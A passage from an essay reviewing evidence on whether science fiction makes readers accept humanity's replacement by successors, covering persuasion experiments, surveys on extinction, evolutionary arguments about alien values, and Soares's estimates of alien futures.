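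Whether the story form itself adds to persuasion is also uncertain. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference in the 14 experiments that compared a story with a plain message of the same content. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments of this kind and found a small advantage for stories, 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 between one day and six months later. The persuasion itself may not have lasted, because the effects of the story and the plain message could have faded together. Stories had no clear advantage in changing beliefs, and openly fictional stories had no clear advantage of any kind after a delay. Absorption in the story helped to explain the immediate advantage but not the later one. Printed stories did no worse than filmed ones, contrary to what Shen and colleagues found.

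Nearly all of these messages were about health, where a leaflet can make the same case as a drama. A plain statement that humanity might join a larger mind would attract far fewer readers than Clarke did. Stories may matter mostly because people choose to spend time with them, and Rahmani and colleagues note that their analysis could not measure this.

### Science fiction about robots and weapons

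*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) describes a field experiment that came close to testing whether a story can make a strange being more welcome. In it, 75 people met a humanlike robot called Telenoid after reading a short story about it, a factual leaflet about it, or nothing. OnFiction (2015) reports that those who read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did. Because the leaflet also gave information about Telenoid, information alone is less likely to explain the difference.

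Everyone met the same robot, so the story changed their reaction without changing anything about Telenoid. This resembles the causal part of the inflation claim. But each group had only about 25 people, and the story was about the same robot they met soon afterwards. Finding a robot less creepy is also very different from wanting robots to inherit the Earth. Feeling less uneasy may even be a more accurate reaction, if the initial unease had no basis.

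Frightening fiction might work in the opposite direction. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", a name that Good Authority describes as a way to draw public attention to a complex issue. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether the name alarms people. Support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concluded that people fear the weapons themselves and that the name does not create the fear, although it does seem to affect media coverage.

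This null result is evidence against the idea that a brief reminder of science fiction can sway opinion. It is weaker evidence about the influence of the films themselves, because most participants had presumably absorbed the ideas in *The Terminator* years before the study. Experimenters can't easily find adults who have never encountered a story about killer robots.

People who identify as science fiction fans tend to show more moral concern for AI. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* found that fan identity was among the four strongest predictors, along with positive emotions towards AI, the belief that technology can have something like a spirit, and prejudice against minds based on what they are made of (which predicted less concern). This fits the idea that fiction widens sympathy, but people who already feel for robots may be more likely to become fans.

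### Palmer's empathy sphere

The novelist and historian Ada Palmer makes a much larger claim in Uncanny Magazine's *Expanding Our Empathy Sphere Using F&SF, a History*. She argues that for more than a century, science fiction and fantasy have been widening people's "empathy sphere," the range of beings they regard as persons equal to themselves.

Palmer's evidence is how stories about the same kind of creature have changed. Kate Wilhelm's *Where Late the Sweet Birds Sang* (1976) depicts clones as defective humans who cannot keep civilisation going, while C. J. Cherryh's *Cyteen* (1988) treats them as full people. The machine that hunts the heroine in *The Terminator* returns in the sequel as a hero who sacrifices himself. Palmer traces this turn from horror to sympathy back to *Frankenstein*, and thinks each repetition makes audiences more willing to question whether the next monster really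 is a monster. She says "the burden of proof is now on the writer" who wants an alien to be a mere monster, since readers will otherwise mourn its death. Yusuke Kishi wanted readers of *From the New World* (2008) to sympathise with his Queerats only gradually, so he had to make them grotesque.

Palmer argues persuasively that the stories changed, but it is harder to show that they changed their readers. Modern viewers may wince at Rosey, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, because they now see real maids differently, a change that owes a great deal to political movements. Writers also belong to the public whose opinions are changing, so novels that treat clones as equals could as easily be a result of wider sympathy as a cause of it. Palmer offers no measurements that would distinguish cause from result.

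The experiments neither confirm nor refute her claim. Rahmani and colleagues found some sign that stories reduce prejudice against outsiders more than they change other opinions, which is the kind of effect her argument requires. But an experiment usually tests one story over days or months, while her claim is about thousands of stories over generations. Many small effects might add up, or each might fade before the next story is read.

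Palmer's examples are nearly all about who deserves rights, but she mentions two works in which humanity turns into something else. Ray Bradbury's "Dark They Were and Golden-Eyed" (1949) presents settlers' slow transformation into Martians as a positive experience. In *Harmony* (2008), Project Itoh asks whether it would be the end of the world if everyone lost self-awareness but carried on with the same activities. A reader whose sympathies had widened in the way Palmer describes would have good reason to dread the second prospect, since nobody would be left to sympathise with.

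### How bad people think extinction would be

Most people say that human extinction would be bad, but they differ more over why. To study this, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said which step was worse, the one from no deaths to 80 per cent or the one from 80 per cent to everyone.

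The step to 80 per cent adds four times as many deaths as the last step, from 80 to 100 per cent, so someone who thinks mainly about the victims should find it worse. The last step should seem worse to someone who thinks mainly about the lost future, because survivors could rebuild after the smaller catastrophe. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the last step find extinction "uniquely bad".

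They tried several versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. In a third, they reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

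| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Most members of the public did not give the lost future the most weight until someone drew their attention to it, but most did when a wonderful future was at stake. Sterility made a clear difference in Britain, while its effect in the United States fell just short of statistical significance.

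These answers matter for supersession because novelists can direct attention in the same way. Stapledon takes the long view, while Clarke focuses on the Greggson family. Taking the long view made participants judge extinction more harshly because they thought about a human future that would never happen. Stapledon's long view can be soothing, though, perhaps because it includes other minds that carry on.

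No version of the study's question includes a successor to humanity. In the "wonderful future" version, participants also read that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. That rules out what Jan Rodricks believed at the end of *Childhood's End*, that the Overmind had kept everything humanity achieved. It is therefore unclear what participants minded losing. A happy species that had inherited our knowledge should console them if they minded the loss of happy lives and accumulated knowledge, but not if they minded the loss of human beings. Adding a version with such a species would help to show which loss mattered to them.

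The design also leaves out the people with the strongest acceptance intuition, because only participants who ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst went on to compare the two steps. In the British group with the plain question, 44 of 257 gave some other ranking, including any participants who would have welcomed the end of humanity.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) did count such people in a more recent study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct within the next hundred years.

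| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 185 people | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| United States, 251 people | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |
| China, 143 people | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |

About three in ten people in each sample did not call extinction bad, which is more than the horrified reactions to Clarke's ending might suggest. The "good" column counts only twelve, seventeen and thirteen people, so the small difference between the countries means little. The column also doesn't show why they approved. Some may have been thinking of animals or of an end to suffering, and some may share Bérubé's low opinion of humanity.

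Most participants pictured a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone. The reasons for calling extinction bad that they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Gentle heirs who arrived after a painless decline and preserved human knowledge would address the concerns about progress and pain, but not obviously the duty to future generations, since the generations people feel bound to protect are presumably human.

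### Questions about successors

Searches found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asked people to judge replacement by aliens, digital minds or other successors, though one may exist. Two recent studies of digital minds each included a related question, but neither question was about being replaced by these minds. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts' median estimate was that 60 per cent of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one came into being. Their reasons for expecting belief included human-like behaviour, emotional attachment and sensational media coverage. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a tech company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience.

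A survey on supersession would have to distinguish approving of a future from being willing to bring it about. Someone might think that a galaxy of wise, happy aliens would be better than a human one and still refuse to help them take over, because he objects to killing, doubts his own judgement, or thinks the decision is not his to make. Bérubé accepts replacement without seeking it, and the few people who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good did not say they would cause it.

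People may fail to act against a risk for reasons other than indifference. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title attributes this to indifference, but voters may feel they can do nothing about AI, or may expect rent and hospital bills to affect them sooner. Coleman and colleagues found the same pattern among people who did care. In one of their American samples, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another sample, asked to rank it against seven everyday issues, placed it below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

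A survey therefore needs at least four questions: whether the successors' future would be good, whether people should try to prevent it, whether they should stand aside, and whether they should help bring it about. Christiano's test for a good successor is a way of asking about the last two, because people have to say what they would give up.

### Readers who already agree

No study found so far, including these, tests whether reading stories about supersession makes people more willing to accept it. Even a survey finding that readers of these stories are far more accepting than other people could not show that the stories caused the difference, because people who were already more accepting may have chosen to read them.

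An invented example shows how large the difference could be even if the novels persuade no one. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 already find supersession acceptable. Novels about it appeal to them, so 40 per cent of them read one, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else.

| | Read a supersession novel | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already accepting | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not accepting | 90 | 810 | 900 |
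| Share accepting | 31% | 7% | 10% |

A researcher who surveyed the town afterwards would find readers more than four times as accepting as non-readers, even though the novels had changed no one's mind. The same result could appear if some other trait, such as curiosity or disgust with humanity, made people more likely both to read the books and to hold the opinion. Asking readers how the books changed their views would not help much, because they may not remember what they thought beforehand.

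Selection can also hide a real effect. A survey of people who finished *Childhood's End* will miss the readers most likely to be horrified by supersession if they give up halfway. It may also find no change if the people who pick up the novel already accept its ending, because they have little room to become more accepting, even though the novel would have swayed someone else.

Assigning books at random solves the main problem, since the two groups should then start with the same opinions on average. It creates a smaller problem because many participants would be reading a novel they would never have chosen, and it may affect them differently from its usual readers. Researchers could ask everyone beforehand which of several novels they would most like to read, then assign the books at random. Among people who wanted to read Clarke, they could compare those who got his novel with those who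 got a detective story, and they could make the same comparison among people who did not want to read him. They would need to ask the questions about successors again some months later, when the feeling of having just finished the book had worn off.

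## What evolutionary theory says about how human real aliens would be

A reader who expects humanity's successors to love and wonder is mistaken only if real successors are less likely to do so than he thinks. Drawing tasks and opinion surveys can't settle that. With no alien to examine, we have to rely on evidence from life on Earth and theories of how life evolves anywhere. Some of this evidence suggests that aliens would be like us, but it supports some kinds of likeness much more than others. Aliens could share our abilities, such as planning and arithmetic, without sharing our social rules, and they could have similar rules but different final values, the things a creature wants for their own sake.

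### Natural selection on other planets

The Oxford biologist Samuel Levin and colleagues describe two ways to predict what aliens are like. One is to extrapolate from Earth. Eye-like organs have evolved here at least forty times, so they may well evolve elsewhere, though no theory rules out aliens without eyes. The other is to reason from the theory of natural selection, which doesn't depend on Earth's chemistry. Natural selection needs only a population whose members vary, pass on their differences and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Levin and colleagues know of no other process that makes things look designed without a designer. They conclude that any alien more complex than a self-copying molecule either evolved by natural selection or had a maker that did.

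In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that watching animals on Earth can teach people "what aliens must be like, how they live, and how they behave", according to a review in Publishers Weekly. The bookseller NHBS reports that he calls natural selection "an inevitable mechanism" and wants people to think about what a trait does rather than how it looks. His publisher, Penguin Random House, gives the example of fish that signal their social status with electric pulses. Aliens might also communicate by electricity, and their signals could serve the same purpose as a human boast.

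Kershenbaum's approach also helps assess the drawings by Ward's students, nearly all of whom drew symmetrical aliens. Animals on Earth tend to have matching left and right sides because that shape helped early animals wriggle along the sea floor. Creatures that evolved in mid-air or in soupy tar might have no symmetry at all, so how good the students' guess was depends on the planet.

Similar reasoning suggests that intelligent aliens would have some kind of social life. No individual could invent a starship alone, so a species that builds one has to pool knowledge over generations, which requires communication. Young that learn most of what they need are likely to be helpless for a long time, and adults have to feed and guard them. Adults who work together need to share the proceeds and deal with cheats. One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought we might as well call an alien's anger at freeloaders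 the same emotion as ours if it arose in a similar way and worked the same way in the alien's brain.

Octopuses show that a species can be good at solving problems without being social. They live mostly alone, and a mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so she teaches her young nothing. The argument that aliens would be social is stronger for species with advanced technology, which are also the ones that could replace us.

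### Minsky's argument that aliens would think like us

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought aliens would also reason like humans. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also argued that some useful ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that every evolving intelligence will come across them first, which he called sparseness.

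He based the idea of sparseness partly on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They went through the simplest Turing machines, a type of elementary rule-following computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Other ways of counting would appear only in much more complicated machines, so a mind that tried simple ideas first would find our way of counting before any other.

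Minsky also asks readers to invent a number system without the number 4. If 2 and 2 make 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the arithmetic is consistent again, the numbers have new names but the same properties as before. If he is right, this gives some support to the novelists in Simons's survey who use mathematics as a common language.

Minsky suspected that the same was true of some ideas about objects, causes and goals, and he thought aliens would also plan and break hard problems into easier ones. He admitted that his arguments were "very weak". Even if they are sound, they don't show what aliens would use these abilities for, since a species can use planning and arithmetic to run a hospital or an invasion. He also assumed that the aliens would be motivated to cooperate, and people facing a successor would want to know whether that was true.

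Sparseness is a poor argument for shared values. Minsky says it must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways, and human values seem complicated. If sparseness did apply to values, it would presumably favour simple ones, such as having more descendants or holding more territory. A species with only those values would be more like Wells's Martians than Karellen.

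### Reasons to expect different minds

Evolution by natural selection could have taken a different course on Earth. Soares guesses that intelligent life could have appeared about a hundred million years earlier if the dinosaurs hadn't prevented it. A technological species with different ancestors might have had different feelings about territory, mates and young. Biologists who emphasise historical accident, as Stephen Jay Gould did, would expect life on another planet, which shares no ancestry with us, to resemble us even less.

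Aliens might also reproduce differently. Yudkowsky attributes the similarity of human minds to sexual reproduction. Each child combines genes from two parents, so the complicated parts of its brain wouldn't fit together if the parents had different designs. As a result, people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and they show them with the same expressions. He asks whether aliens would reproduce sexually, swap small pieces of genetic material as bacteria do, or form colonies like fungi. Without sexual reproduction, members of one species might differ far more than people do, so someone who had met one kind alien would know little about the rest.

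Some aliens may be groups. Levin and colleagues point out that life on Earth became complex through a few big steps in which things that used to reproduce separately became parts of something larger. Genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies, and some insects into colonies. These steps are rare because almost all conflict between the parts has to disappear. Slime mould groups can contain unrelated cells, so cells that cheat can spread and limit cooperation. The cells of a human body avoid this problem because they all descend from one cell and share its genes. Unrelated partners can also avoid conflict if neither can reproduce without the other, as with aphids and the bacteria that supply them with nutrients.

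Levin and colleagues expect complex aliens to have gone through steps like these, possibly more of them than any species on Earth. They imagine a "society of societies", in which each colony specialises in one task and can't survive without the others. Stapledon's group minds are similar, except that telepathy holds them together. Such a creature might value one of its members about as much as a person values a skin cell. In Lem's *The Invincible*, the crew risk others to rescue one crew member. The creature might see no sense in doing that, or in asking any of its members for consent.

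A species may also redesign itself once it has the technology. Minsky concedes that his arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. After that, he says, "we may be unable to sympathize with what they come to regard as important." He still hopes that they would keep track of space and time in ways we could follow. Aliens who can reach Earth have probably been able to alter their own minds for a long time, so evolutionary theory is least useful for predicting what the aliens most likely to replace us would be like.

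Aliens who redesigned themselves could become kinder or crueller. They would presumably start from the values evolution gave them, but a small group might choose for everyone else. The aliens who arrive here would also be an unusual sample. If some civilisations altered themselves to enjoy a quiet life at home and others to spread, humanity would meet the ones that spread. Their expansion would reveal little about what they wanted because, as Soares points out, many different goals give a species reasons to expand.

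### Kin, neighbours and strangers

Suppose that evolution does make aliens devoted to one another. A simple calculation shows why they might still not care about outsiders. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964, a tendency to help relatives spreads when

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper.

Benefit and cost are measured in offspring, and relatedness is the degree to which two individuals share genes. Levin and colleagues use termites as an example. A worker shares half her genes with her offspring and, on average, half with her siblings. She therefore passes on as many copies of her genes by helping her mother raise another sibling as by having another child herself, and helping is probably more efficient.

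In an invented species, an act of help might leave the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. Helping a relative can still spread the helper's genes, because relatives share some of them. Helping an unrelated neighbour may benefit the helper directly, if the neighbour returns a favour of the same size.

| Who gets the help | Relatedness | Chance of a return favour | Expected gain for the helper's genes | More than the cost of 1? |
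|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brother or sister | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | Yes |
| An unrelated neighbour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | Yes |
| A stranger who will never return the favour | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Helping the stranger still brings the helper no evolutionary gain, even if it lets the stranger have three thousand more offspring. So evolution could produce a planet of loving families and honest traders who care nothing for outsiders. It could also favour robbing outsiders, since a raid that loses the raider one offspring but brings home enough food to raise two is a net gain for the raider, whatever happens to the victims. Many ants cooperate almost perfectly within their colony and fight neighbouring colonies.

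*SETI and Altruism* (Centauri Dreams, 2020), a dialogue about the search for alien signals, applies similar reasoning to radio messages. A message could take centuries or millennia to arrive and might never get a reply. Neither helping kin nor trading favours gives a species much reason to send one, though it might still want to spread a religion or send a last message before it died out. People facing a much more powerful species would likewise be unrelated to it and might have nothing to offer in return.

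But humans evolved under the same rule, and some of them send money to strangers on other continents. Evolution gave people feelings that roughly tracked their genetic interests but can extend beyond them. Soares suggests that three conditions made this possible: our ancestors depended on people outside their families, they couldn't calculate exactly what each kindness would gain them, and natural selection hasn't had time to remove the surplus kindness. A species might not meet all three. For example, creatures that could smell exactly how closely they were related might never have needed general goodwill.

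Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would be grudging trade partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly. He imagines ant-people who long to murder humans and lay eggs in their corpses but keep the peace only because humans are well defended.

Humans have come to care about a wider range of beings as they have gained power and knowledge, and Soares expects their descendants to treat even weak aliens well. Another species might change in the same way, but only if it already had some concern for outsiders. Christiano's golden rule for aliens depends on such concern.

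### From social rules to final values

Two species can keep the same rule for different reasons. One may trade honestly because it values honesty, and the other because cheaters lose customers. They behave alike until they meet someone they can safely cheat. A much stronger species could safely cheat humans, so humans could infer little about how it would treat them from its long record of dealing fairly with equals.

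Evolutionary theory therefore supports some of the traits that readers like in fictional successors much better than others. Love of offspring is a reasonable guess for a species with a few slow-growing young. Curiosity helps any animal that lives by learning, though some aliens might lose interest once a discovery had no further use. Grief could easily come with strong attachments. None of these arguments makes humour, music or reverence likely. The theory strongly supports the planning and calculation of Clarke's Karellen, but gives less support to his fondness for Stormgren. The spiritual kinship that Stapledon's narrator finds among the strangest beings in the cosmos has the least support.

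More overlap with human values would not always be better. Soares thinks a species that shares some of our concerns is more likely than a wholly alien one to create things we would love, but also things we would hate.

### Soares's estimates of alien and human futures

Soares has estimated how good the future would be under different rulers. He considers the part of the universe humanity could reach before running into the cosmic horizon or the borders of an advanced alien civilisation. The table gives the categories he worked out with Rob Bensinger, with his odds converted to rounded percentages. It combines two categories that he calls "Meh". The third column covers humans who never build superintelligent AI and are never conquered. The fourth covers the same humans when aliens or alien-built AI might conquer them.

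| Outcome | Soares's definition | Humans left alone | Humans who may be conquered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
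| Meh | Worse, but no worse than an empty universe | 14% | 58% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0 |

The last column depends on his guess about who ends up in control. He gives evolved aliens 50 per cent, misaligned AI built by aliens 30 per cent and humans 20 per cent. Subtracting the AI and human shares shows roughly what he thinks of aliens alone. He expects misaligned AI to fill the universe with something worthless, so I assume its 30 per cent all falls under Meh. A random alien species then has about a 40 per cent chance of a Pretty Good future, a 50 per cent chance of a Meh one, only a 3 or 4 per cent chance of either utopia, and a 5 or 6 per cent chance of something worse than an empty universe. These figures are for a species that has built superintelligent AI and made it serve the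 species' own goals.

Soares expects a "big factor drop" in value between each of these futures and the next: humans with well-aligned superintelligent AI, humans without it, aliens, and misaligned AI. He thinks a future run by aliens would probably be much better than an empty universe but orders of magnitude worse than one run by unaided humans. He ranks aliens above misaligned AI because they are more likely to have lived in societies and because evolution selects for whatever lasts across generations, while developers in a race train AI for whatever makes it clever soonest. He thinks selecting for what lasts is more likely to produce some values we share, but he says he could easily be wrong.

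All these numbers are Soares's own judgements, which he calls "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". They depend on his values as well as his beliefs about aliens. One commenter stopped filling in his own probabilities because he couldn't tell what "value" meant, and was told to use his own idea of what is good. Two people who agreed on every fact about an alien species could therefore put its future in different rows. Barnett, who sees value in satisfying even dull wishes, would probably rate many alien futures higher than Soares does.

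Soares also doubts that aliens would soon take our place if we died out. He argues that the nearest ones are probably more than a hundred million light-years away, since closer ones that tended to expand might have reached Earth already. Even at nearly the speed of light, they would take more than a hundred million years to get here.

Soares estimates that alien successors would have a little under a one in two chance of creating a future that is at least Pretty Good, and about a one in twenty chance of making the universe worse than empty. By these estimates, a reader who assumes they would use the universe well is too optimistic, but a reader who expects them to make it worse than empty is further off.
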